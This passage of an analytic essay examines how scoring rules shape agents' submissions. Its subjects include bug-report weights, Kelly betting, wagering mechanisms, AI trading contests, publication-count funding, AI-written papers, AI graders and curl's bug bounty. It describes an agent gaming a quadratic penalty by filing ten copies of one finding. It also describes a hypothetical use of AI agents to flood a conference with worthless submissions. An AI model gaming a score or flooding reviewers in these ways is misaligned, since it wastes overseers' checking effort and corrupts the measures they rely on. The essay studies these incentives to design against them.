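Let p be the agent's conviction in a report and w the weight it gives that report. The simplest score adds up the weights of the valid reports, so its expected value is Σ w·p. Moving 0.1 of weight from the 0.8 report to the 0.9 report raises the expected score by 0.01, and moving weight to any report with a higher p also raises it. The agent therefore puts all its weight on the 0.9 report, which is also the only report it would file if the company scored it by the average.

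The agent will spread its weight only if each further bit of weight on the same report is worth less than the last. A quadratic penalty has this effect:

score = Σ w·p − ½ Σ w².

A little more weight on a report now adds p per unit to the first term and w per unit to the penalty, for a net gain of p − w. If one report had a higher net gain than another, the agent would shift weight towards it. At the best division, every report with any weight therefore has the same net gain, λ. So w = p − λ for reports with a conviction above λ, and w = 0 for the rest.

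The weights have to add up to 1, which determines λ. If the agent uses its top three reports, then 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 3λ = 1, so λ is 0.433 and the weights are about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17. The fourth report has a conviction of 0.4, which is below λ, so its weight is 0.

The company can encourage more or less spreading by changing the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is (c/2) Σ w², the weights become (p − λ)/c.

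| Penalty strength, c | Weights, from the strongest report down | Reports filed | Recipient's value after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60, 0.40 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 | 3 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.20, 0.07 | 4 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.28, 0.25, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 | 8 | 1.40 |

The company can use the weights to work out how far apart two convictions are, but not how high either one is. With c at 2, a report that has 0.05 more weight than another was given with 0.1 more conviction, but the company can't tell whether the two convictions are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.2.

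This is a serious weakness when an agent has little to offer. The weaker agent from the last section, with one report at 0.3 and nine at 0.1, still has to assign all of its weight. With c at 2, it puts 0.19 on its best report and 0.09 on each of the others. It files all ten, and the company loses 1.30, more than twice what it lost under a limit of five.

The company can fix this by letting agents hold weight back and crediting them 0.25, the checking cost, for each unit they don't use. Agents then put weight on a report only if its conviction is above 0.25. The weaker agent files one report, the stronger agent files five, and the company gets 1.80 from the two, as it did under the flat charge. But the company again needs to know the checking cost.

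### Kelly's rule

Gamblers have always been able to hold money back. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of it they should stake. His rule, which Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, use to score AI agents, is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that pays r dollars of profit per dollar staked and wins with probability p, the best fraction of wealth to stake is

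f = (rp − (1 − p))/r.

Suppose a bet at even odds has a 60 percent chance of winning. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything, since each dollar returns $1.20 on average. After ten such bets, expected wealth is about six times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing. Kelly's rule sets the stake at 20 percent of current wealth, which then grows by about 2 percent per bet in the long run.

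The rule also sets a threshold for acting. At odds of 3 to 1, the stake is zero unless the chance of winning is above 25 percent, the same threshold that a penalty of a third of a point produces for bug reports. Above the threshold, the stake grows with the estimated chance of winning, from 7 percent of wealth at a 30 percent chance to 20 percent at a 40 percent chance.

Overconfidence makes gamblers bet too much. A gambler who believes the 60 percent bet is a 70 percent bet will stake 40 percent of their wealth each time, and will slowly go broke despite having a real advantage. Staking half that amount would be exactly right. Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of what the formula recommended, partly to guard against overconfidence.

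In a race where one horse must win, a Kelly bettor divides all their money among the horses in proportion to each one's chance of winning. With fair odds, the expected growth rate is

D(p\*‖q) − D(p\*‖p),

where p\* stands for the true probabilities, q for those implied by the odds and p for the bettor's own. D measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The bettor's wealth grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the odds are.

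### Forecasters who bet against each other

A bookmaker sets the odds for a Kelly bettor, but forecasters can also bet directly against one another. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a way to do this without outside money. Each forecaster gives a probability and stakes an amount w. Once the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule gives each forecast a score s, and the forecaster receives

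w × (s − average score, weighted by stakes).

Suppose Ann stakes $10 on a forecast of 80 percent, Ben stakes $30 on 50 percent, and the score is 1 minus the squared error. If the event happens, Ann scores 0.96 and Ben scores 0.75. The average weighted by stake is about 0.80, so Ben pays Ann about $1.58. If the event doesn't happen, Ann pays Ben about $2.93. If the true probability is 80 percent, Ann gains about 68 cents on average.

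Honest forecasting is the best policy under two assumptions. The first is that forecasters care only about their expected winnings. If a forecaster stakes w out of a total of W, their payout includes their own score multiplied by w(1 − w/W), which is positive as long as someone else has staked something. The forecaster therefore maximizes their expected payout by maximizing their expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means forecasting honestly.

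The second assumption is that forecasters would not change their minds after seeing other people's forecasts and stakes. Without this assumption, Ann might reason that others will stake more when the event is likely. Her own score would then count for more when the event happens, so she could gain by forecasting a slightly higher probability than she believes.

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) proves that the squared-error version is essentially the only one with a particular set of desirable properties. One is that nobody gains by splitting a stake across several accounts, which was the easiest way around a limit on reports. The paper also finds that the method still works well when people do learn from each other.

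The amounts people stake are less informative than their forecasts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that a rational forecaster stakes nothing if they expect to do worse than average and as much as possible if they expect to do better. This is the same problem as with linear weights, and Luo and colleagues solve it in the same way, with a quadratic penalty. Their payout is

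w × (s − b − c·w),

where b is a baseline that depends only on the other forecasters. Someone who expects to beat the baseline by a has an expected payout of a·w − c·w², which is highest when w = a/(2c). The stake is therefore proportional to the expected advantage. Because other people's stakes no longer affect how much a forecaster's own score counts, honesty is the best policy even for people who learn from others. The organiser may lose money, but only up to a limit it can set in advance.

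In experiments, language models learned how much to stake from their own internal states, and the stakes determined each model's weight in a combined prediction. The combined predictions were about as accurate as those of systems that learn the weights centrally.

### Ten copies of one finding

A quadratic penalty gives agents a new reason to file copies. When c is 1, the agent with ten possible reports scores 0.62 by dividing its weight among the top three. If it instead files the 0.9 report ten times, with a weight of 0.1 on each copy, the first term of the score is 0.9 and the penalty falls to 0.05. Its score rises to 0.85, and the company has to check ten reports that describe at most one flaw.

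To prevent this, the company can group reports by the flaw they describe and apply the penalty to the total weight on each flaw. An agent that puts all its weight on the 0.9 flaw then scores 0.40, however many copies it files.

The company can also score the whole set of reports without using weights. Suppose it pays 1 for each flaw that at least one valid report identifies. If the reports on a flaw succeed or fail independently, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected score is the sum over all flaws of

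1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The table shows the expected score when every report has a 50 percent chance of being valid.

| Reports | Each on a different flaw | Independent attempts at one flaw | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If a report must add at least 0.25 to be worth checking, a second independent attempt at the same flaw just meets that threshold and a third falls short. This kind of score has diminishing returns (it is "submodular"), meaning that a report never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But a copy adds zero rather than losing points, so the company still needs a penalty to discourage copying. It also has to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same finding.

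Kelly's rule accounts for overlap between bets automatically, because it maximizes the expected logarithm of total wealth. Five bets of 20 percent on the same result in a match therefore count as a single bet of everything.

### Authors who rank their own papers

Scientists know things about their own papers that reviewers don't. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), the statistician Weijie Su proposed a way to use this knowledge. An author with several submissions to a conference ranks them from best to worst. The conference then replaces the reviewers' scores with the closest set of scores, by squared distance, that fits the ranking.

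Suppose reviewers give papers A, B and C scores of 6, 7 and 4, and the author ranks A first, B second and C third. The scores for A and B contradict the ranking, so both papers get the average of the two, 6.5, while C stays at 4. The total is still 17. As with a fixed total weight, the author can't use the ranking to raise every paper's score.

Su proves that honest ranking is best for the author if the author knows the true order, the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, and the author's benefit from a score is convex. Convex means that an extra point is worth at least as much on a high-scoring paper as on a low-scoring one. Honest rankings also make the adjusted scores more accurate on average.

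A fixed cutoff for acceptance can break the last condition. Suppose an author expects scores of 7 and 5.5 for two papers, and the conference accepts anything above 6. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, so only one paper gets in. If the author reverses the ranking, both papers get 6.25 and both get in.

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tried the idea with authors at a large AI conference. Most papers had several authors, so the experiment compared ways of combining their rankings. One way was to adjust scores one author at a time until every paper had a single adjusted score. These scores had smaller estimated errors than the reviewers' original scores. The rankings didn't affect which papers the conference accepted, so the experiment is better evidence that authors know something useful than that they would reveal it when acceptance was at stake.

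Ranking doesn't discourage anyone from submitting more papers, since adding a weak paper at the bottom of the list doesn't hurt the papers above it. Ranking may even favor prolific authors. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the experiment, discusses the concern that they would benefit most, because a longer ranking contains more information.

### AI agents with real money

Trading contests test how AI agents behave when every action uses part of a limited fund. In autumn 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. Four lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Gemini made 238 trades and lost $5,671. Claude Sonnet made only 38 and still lost $3,081. Alibaba's Qwen won with a profit of $2,232. It made 43 trades, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*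 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

Nof1 said that trading costs dominated the results in early runs, because agents took quick, tiny profits that the fees wiped out. Fees mattered less in the contest. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees, less than a quarter of its loss. Qwen paid the most, $1,654, because it made a few very large trades.

Nof1 then gave eight models $10,000 in each of four contests on US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, with 158 trades. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions, so its infrequent trading in the first contest was not a fixed trait.

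Two studies from early 2026 give trade counts for more models. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. KellyBench simulates betting on a season of English Premier League football, and its figures for AI models are averages of five runs.

| Test | Agent | Trades or bets | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
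| Prediction Arena | GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% |
| Prediction Arena | Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% |
| Prediction Arena | GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Prediction Arena | Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% |
| Prediction Arena | Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% |
| Prediction Arena | Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% |
| KellyBench | Human betting modeller | 39 | +5.1% |
| KellyBench | GPT-5.4 | 115 | −7.9% |
| KellyBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 202 | −11.2% |
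| KellyBench | GLM-5 | 221 | −51.6% |
| KellyBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | −66.0% |
| KellyBench | Kimi K2.5 | 178 | −89.6% |

Agents that made more trades generally did worse, but Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades in Prediction Arena and had the worst return. In the first five weeks, 15 percent of the positions it held to settlement made money, compared with 52 percent for Grok 4.20. The six models could also trade on another exchange, Polymarket, where Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades and finished first because the other five lost money.

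The KellyBench agents lost money mainly because their probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers'. The bookmakers also kept a margin of about 5 percent. Under Kelly's rule, an agent with no advantage should stake next to nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked this out and switched to penny bets, since the rules required at least one bet per matchday. The agents were rarely this careful in other runs. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly's rule but never used it when betting, and six runs ended with no money. The human result covers only one season, and the modeller's own probabilities implied a 38 percent chance of a loss.

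Stakes don't always reflect an agent's conviction either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two large groups of trading agents that ordinary users had set up. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded with real money and paid a 2.3 percent fee on every swap. At that rate, an account that moved all its money in and out of a coin ten times would lose 37 percent of it even if the price never changed. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts finished in profit.

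The second group traded mostly with simulated money. The typical agent borrowed enough to hold five times its stake, whether the market was calm or nearly six times as volatile. How much it borrowed depended heavily on a risk setting the user had picked. The group lost about $217,000 over seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so bad trades lost more money than fees did.

Some tests have gone better. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents made money in live markets and often beat a buy-and-hold strategy. But results varied widely, and one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39 to +22 percent depending on its language model.

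These tests ran for days or months on models that have since been replaced, and most of the agents had not been trained on the score. But they show that charging an agent for every trade isn't enough to make it selective if it overestimates its advantage.

### One prize and one total

A contest with a single prize can discourage the caution that Kelly's rule encourages. Suppose ten contestants stake everything on each of three 60 percent bets at even odds. Each has a 22 percent chance of winning all three and finishing with eight times their money. A careful contestant who stakes 20 percent each time can finish with at most 1.73 times their money, and so has a 91 percent chance of losing to at least one of the ten. Prediction Arena limits each position to 15 percent of an account because a model that bet everything and lost could not continue.

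Witkowski et al. show how to keep a single prize without rewarding recklessness. The organiser draws the winner at random, and each forecaster's chance of winning is their payout from a betting scheme like Lambert's with equal stakes. A forecaster then raises their chance of winning by raising their expected score. However, the best forecaster often wins nothing.

Mistaken beliefs lower an agent's expected score less under portfolio weights with a quadratic penalty than under Kelly bets. If the agent with ten reports wrongly believes that its 0.6 report is a 0.9 report, it gives that report 0.37 of its weight instead of 0.17, and its expected score falls only from 0.62 to 0.59. An agent that is too optimistic about all its reports by the same amount chooses the same weights as it would with correct beliefs.

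The fixed total causes more trouble when the company uses the score to decide whom to pay. The agent with twelve reports at 0.6 splits its weight equally among them and files them all, so the company gains as much as it would under the flat charge. But that agent's expected score is only 0.56. The agent whose top three reports are worth 1.55 to the company scores 0.62, so this second agent would earn more for less useful work.

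The company could give a larger total to agents that have done well, just as gamblers have more to stake after they win. But it would then have to decide how much to give newcomers, and anyone could collect that amount again by opening another account. Gamblers can't gain this way, because a second account doesn't give them more money to stake.

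## Does counting papers lower their quality?

Governments and universities rewarded researchers for the number of papers they published long before AI could write any. If the theory is right, this should have produced more papers of lower average quality. The average could fall because researchers publish weak papers they would once have left unpublished (selection), or because they spend less time on each paper (dilution).

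Publishing a larger share of less-cited papers lowers the average number of citations without making any paper worse. Suppose a university publishes ten papers a year that attract ten citations each and ten that attract two each. It then starts publishing 13 more a year, three that attract ten citations each and ten that attract two. Its average falls from 6 citations to about 5.2, while its total rises from 120 to 170. Whether the change does harm depends on whether the extra papers are worth the time it takes to review and read them.

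### Australia pays by the paper

In 1995 Australia added publication counts to the formula that divides research money among its universities. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated that each publication brought a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 1,089 in 2000. An article in *Nature* earned the university no more than one in an obscure journal.

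Butler sorted the journals in a large citation index into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked what share of the world's papers in each group came from Australian universities. The table shows how each share changed before and after universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
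|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

The universities published about 37,700 indexed papers in 1988–92 and 60,000 in 1996–2000. In eight of the nine fields Butler examined, the number of papers grew fastest in the least cited quarter of journals. In the ninth, medicine, it grew very slightly faster in the third quarter of journals.

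These figures fit selection better than dilution. If researchers had done all their work more hastily, Australia would probably have lost ground in the most cited journals, but it gained there too.

Butler also checked other explanations. Staff numbers grew no faster than before. Reforms in 1988 had turned many colleges into universities, but the new institutions accounted for less than a third of the extra papers. Hospitals, government laboratories and CSIRO, the national research organisation, received no money under the formula, and their output showed no turning point at that time.

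The comparison with hospitals and laboratories makes a cause common to all Australian research unlikely, but it can't rule out something else that changed only in universities, such as the rules for promotion.

The evidence for a fall in impact is weaker. An earlier paper by Butler, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia fell from sixth among 11 wealthy countries in citation impact in 1988 to tenth by 1993. That drop came before the formula counted any publications.

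### The dispute over Australia

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research. They argued that paying for output, if it affects quality at all, improves it.

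Butler replied the same year. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019), she argued that universities knew the policy was coming and responded before it formally began. She also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal is necessarily poor, and pointed out that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, though growth there was slower.

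Early reactions could explain why output rose before 1995, but they explain less convincingly why the citation ranking was already falling between 1988 and 1993. Butler's second point is reasonable, though it limits what her own data can show. If low-impact journals don't imply low quality, the table shows where the extra papers appeared and little about how good they were.

The reanalysis has a similar limit. A longer series shows that Australian research did not suffer lasting damage, but it can't show what would have happened without the formula. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (2018), a post about a later claim of rapid growth, suggests that the databases may have expanded to cover more publications. It accepts the figures for papers and citations but objects to crediting Australia's funding system for them.

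Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of quality measure. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Higher output per researcher went with more citations per paper, after adjusting for field, but also with a smaller share of papers in top journals. The study compares regions rather than ways of paying researchers, so it doesn't show how rewarding researchers for papers would affect quality.

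Norway also pays universities for publications, but it pays more for those in higher-ranked outlets. According to *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, a study of the Norwegian system found neither a decline in impact nor a shift towards lower-impact journals. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* replies to a comparison of Norway and Australia which claimed that Norway's system worked better. It argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts this claim. So it remains unclear whether Norway's higher payments for higher-ranked outlets kept quality from falling.

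Indonesia offers clearer evidence that researchers look for the easiest output that counts. Its guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, but didn't distinguish journal articles from conference papers. Purnell found that conference papers, which are often quicker to publish, then grew to a share of Indonesian output far above global norms, a pattern that appeared in no other country in South East Asia. Purnell infers from the timing and wording of the guidelines that they caused this growth, after testing several other explanations.

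Together, these cases give good reason to think that rewards for publication affect how much researchers publish and where, but they don't establish that the papers get worse.

### How careless methods could spread

Quality could also fall without any researcher responding to the reward. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates a population of laboratories that never cheat or try to game the system. The laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives (findings of an effect that doesn't exist) but also fewer studies.

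In each round, laboratories test hypotheses and try to publish the results. An old laboratory then closes and a new one opens, copying the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot, with small random changes. The simulation repeats this up to a million times.

The false positive rate depends on effort, e, and on power, W, which is the chance of detecting an effect that does exist:

false positive rate = W/(1 + (1 − W)e).

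With W at 0.8, an effort of 75 gives a false positive rate of 5 percent, the usual standard in many sciences. The table shows the effects of lower effort if one hypothesis in ten is true.

| Effort | False positive rate | True findings per 100 tests | False findings per 100 tests | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8 | 60 | 88% |

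The most careless laboratory gets 68 positive results from 100 tests, while the most careful gets 12 or 13. The careless one also finishes its tests sooner. It therefore publishes far more, new laboratories copy it, and average effort falls with each generation.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from the written description and got the same decline. They also found a coding error in the original program, which ignored differences in how often laboratories repeated earlier studies, so those differences could not affect a laboratory's success. In the corrected version, careless replications at first bring more success than new research, so laboratories do more and more of them, and for a brief period do almost nothing else. Once effort has fallen far enough, careless new research brings more success, and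 the false positive rate still ends up at about 67 percent. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a published correction and left their conclusions unchanged.

The result depends on four assumptions: positive results are easier to publish than negative ones, journals can't tell a careless positive result from a careful one, success depends on the number of publications, and new laboratories inherit the methods of successful ones. If journals published every result, carelessness would no longer produce more publishable findings per test. Careless laboratories would still work faster, so effort could still fall, but they would gain less by being careless.

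Scoring laboratories by the share of their findings that are true would also change the outcome. The careful laboratory in the table would win by 64 percent to 12 percent. But someone would have to find out which findings are true. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* reproduced the decline and then simulated audits of randomly chosen laboratories, so only some laboratories would need to be checked.

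Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24 percent, and it did not improve over time despite repeated calls for larger studies. Meanwhile, competition increased in at least some fields. The average number of papers that evolutionary biologists had published when France's national research centre hired them rose from 12.5 in 2005 to 22 in 2013.

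This is consistent with the idea that pressure to publish keeps poor methods in use. But the simulation predicts that methods get worse, and statistical power stayed flat. Researchers may also run small studies because they can't afford larger ones.

### What changed when writing became cheap

AI has made papers easier to write without much changing the rewards for publishing them. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They looked for statistical traces of AI writing in abstracts and counted an author as a language model user from the first paper that showed them. They then compared each user's output before and after that paper with the output of similar authors whose abstracts showed none.

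Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on the biology site bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89 percent on bioRxiv. That makes sense if language models mainly save people the trouble of writing in a second language.

The figures may overstate the effect of the models. Each new paper is another opportunity for an author to be detected as a user, so authors are more likely to be classed as new users during a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

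To measure quality, they recorded whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without traces of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in one, but among papers with traces, those with more complex prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 AI conference showed the same reversal.

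Sophisticated prose has therefore become a worse guide to a paper's merit, which makes screening harder for editors. But this comparison is between different papers, so it doesn't show that authors who began publishing more also began doing worse research.

*More Versus Better, Part III*, published in the management journal Organization Science, reports that submissions to the journal have risen 42 percent since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text, which is of lower quality than human writing. Editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, and rarely invite revisions. So the journal's published papers may be as good as before, even though the average submission is worse and editors have more submissions to read.

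The journal's AI task force also examined whether incentives contributed to the rise. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas introduced a list of 24 business journals, and some universities soon sent many more papers to them. The task force paired these universities with others that had published similar amounts before the list appeared but had not reacted this way. After ChatGPT's launch, AI-generated submissions increased more from the universities that had responded to the list.

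This is useful evidence because the task force identified the responsive universities from their behaviour before 2021. Those universities could still differ from the others in ways that matter. For example, if more of their researchers write English as a second language, those researchers would have more reason to use AI, whatever their universities rewarded. The task force calls the analysis imperfect.

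Submission counts alone can't show whether counting papers lowers their quality. arXiv's monthly total doubled in the two years before it introduced its cap, but the total would have been the same if the new papers had been excellent.

### Could weak papers help good ones get accepted?

Many AI conferences accept about the same share of submissions every year, whereas a journal can respond to a flood of weak papers by rejecting a larger share. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 25.5 percent of submissions on average from 2021 to 2025, and that the rate typically varied by only about half a percentage point. The paper argues that someone could exploit this by using AI agents to submit many weak papers that are meant to be rejected, so that the conference accepts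 more of the others.

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 ordinary papers and accepts 25 percent, or 2,500. Someone adds 2,000 worthless ones. If the conference still accepts 25 percent, it now takes 3,000 papers. Reviewers reject all the worthless ones, so 3,000 of the 10,000 ordinary papers get in, a rate of 30 percent. In general, if the conference accepts a share α of all papers, the share of ordinary papers that get in is

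α × (1 + worthless papers/ordinary papers).

This argument is hypothetical, and Shan and colleagues describe no conference where anyone has done this. The scheme would also be an inefficient way to gain acceptances. An author with 20 typical papers among the 10,000 could expect six acceptances instead of five, while other authors would get the other 499 extra places. The 2,000 worthless papers would cost $30,000 at $15 each, an estimate that Shan and colleagues cite for an automated research system. The scheme would be worth more to an author whose papers were all just below the usual cutoff.

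The same arithmetic applies even when nobody plans it. If 2,000 honest authors each submit a weak paper because their universities count papers, a conference that keeps its acceptance rate at 25 percent will accept 500 papers it would otherwise have rejected. Counting papers could therefore lower the standard of published work even if every author's best paper stayed as good as before.

A conference can prevent this by deciding in advance roughly how many papers to accept. Shan and colleagues suggest doing so, but note that it could force the conference to reject good work in an unusually strong year. Organisers could also remove the worthless papers before calculating the acceptance rate, though someone would still have to identify them.

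It's hard to tell whether the standard has already fallen. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from about 6,700 in 2019 to over 30,000 in 2025, by Shan and colleagues' count, and the number of accepted papers grew with them. But many more people now work in AI, so there may also be many more good papers.

### Can graders supply a measure of quality?

Averages, charges and portfolio weights all require someone to judge each paper. A limit on submissions can be enforced without judging papers, but it gives researchers no reason to choose their best work unless better work earns more. In mathematics a computer can check some results, as with the OpenAI proofs that came with code. Most research can't be checked this way, and reviewers are already short of time.

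AI reviewers are the obvious way to get more reviews, but Kusumegi and colleagues consider it an open question whether they would help. At Organization Science, over 30 percent of reviews already show some AI involvement. The journal found that these reviews are harder to read and focus more narrowly on theory, with less attention to data and methods. Its editors rely more on reviews written by people.

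Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment directly in *TASTE* by asking AI models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it.

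With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. The best result is therefore at the edge of what luck could produce, and the below-chance result may be bad luck too. Still, the test suggests that models don't become good judges of research simply by becoming more capable. Judging a finished paper may be easier than judging a proposal, since the reviewer can see the results.

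Suppose an accepted paper earns 1 point and a rejected one loses a third of a point. If the grader is perfect, submitting a paper raises an agent's expected score only when the paper has more than a 25 percent chance of being good. As with bug reports, the penalty no longer deters even bad submissions once the grader wrongly accepts a quarter of them. A grader that is right 60 percent of the time would accept 40 percent of them.

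Raising the charge to 0.82 would restore the 25 percent threshold. But a paper with a 90 percent chance of being good would then earn only 0.24 on average, compared with 0.87 under a perfect grader and the original charge. Authors would have much less reason to write good papers. If the grader is right 77 percent of the time, a charge of 0.57 restores the threshold, and the same paper earns 0.55 on average.

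Adding graders helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent graders are each right 77 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 87 percent of the time. Matching just one of those graders would take 13 independent graders who are each right 60 percent of the time. Thirteen copies of one model would probably share many of the same errors, so they would do worse than 13 independent graders.

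### A trial that could settle the question

A research funder could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning university departments to two payment schemes. Half would receive money for each paper they published, and the other half would receive a fixed grant of the same average size, so that any difference would come from how the money was paid. The funder would measure changes from the day it announced the trial, in case departments reacted early, as Butler believes Australian universities did.

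The funder would also collect every manuscript the departments submitted, including those that journals rejected. Experts would rate a random sample without knowing who wrote each paper or how the department was paid, and other laboratories would repeat some of the experiments. If half the findings from departments on fixed grants held up, and the funder wanted to detect a drop to 45 percent in the other departments, it would need to repeat about 1,600 studies from each group. Detecting a drop to 40 percent would take about 400 from each. Both numbers would have to be higher if papers from the same department tended to succeed or fail together. This would be expensive, so the funder might rely on expert ratings for most papers and repeat only enough studies to check whether the ratings matched the results.

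The sample would have to include each researcher's best paper as well as a random selection. If the best papers got worse, researchers were dividing their effort among too many papers. If the best papers stayed as good and only the additional ones were weak, the funder would compare the value of those additional papers with the hours editors and reviewers spent on them.

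## Do bounties cause floods of weak bug reports?

The software project curl unintentionally ran something close to such a trial for bug reports. It paid for reports of security flaws for almost seven years, stopped on 31 January 2026, and kept publishing figures on the reports it received. curl is a free tool for transferring data over networks. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and Stenberg says in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

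People disagree about why weak reports multiplied in 2024 and 2025. Stenberg suspected the bounties, which give people a reason to submit reports on the chance of being paid. Bugcrowd blames AI for making convincing reports almost effortless to write.

These causes can also work together, because filing a report is worthwhile for a researcher when its chance of being valid exceeds the cost of writing it divided by the reward for a valid one. Suppose a valid report earns $1,150, roughly curl's average payment, plus public credit that the researcher values at $50. Suppose also that writing a report used to take $100 worth of time and now takes $1.

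| Cost of writing a report | Threshold with bounty and credit | Threshold with credit only |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8.3% | Never worth filing |
| $1 | 0.08% | 2% |

When reports take little effort to write, a bounty makes almost any report worth filing. Without the bounty, a report still needs only a 2 percent chance of being valid to be worth filing. Ending the bounty therefore deters hopeless reports, but not those from a researcher with a good tool and a plausible finding.

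### The paid years

The project launched its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By around the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 of them, or 15 percent, as flaws. Stenberg wrote then that rubbish reports had never been a big problem, because the team could usually spot them quickly. Six years into the programme, he counted 520 reports and 78 flaws, still 15 percent.

The share of new reports that were genuine was already falling. In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimated that about 5 percent of that year's reports were genuine and about 20 percent were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by AI. Other weak reports showed no clear sign of AI.

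Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. That works out to 10 to 80 person-hours for each real flaw when 15 percent of reports were valid, and 30 to 240 when 5 percent were.

The bounty alone can't explain the timing of the decline. Curl's programme had been running since 2019, and the average payment had barely changed, from about $1,100 per flaw by the start of 2024 to about $1,150 when the programme closed. By then curl had confirmed 87 flaws and researchers had received over $100,000. The decline began slowly in the second half of 2024 and sped up in 2025, which fits better with reports becoming easier to write.

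HackerOne gave Stenberg figures for other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply while those of the other programmes stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Researchers could use the same AI tools on all these projects, so neither bounties nor the ease of writing reports with AI is enough by itself to explain curl's increase.

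Something must have made curl a more attractive target. Stenberg leaves open what it was, but it may have been fame, since he had noted years earlier that a flaw in curl could be a "feather in the hat" for a researcher. Flat totals can also hide a short surge, and Node.js had one serious enough that it began to require a minimum Signal.

### Payment stops and reports double

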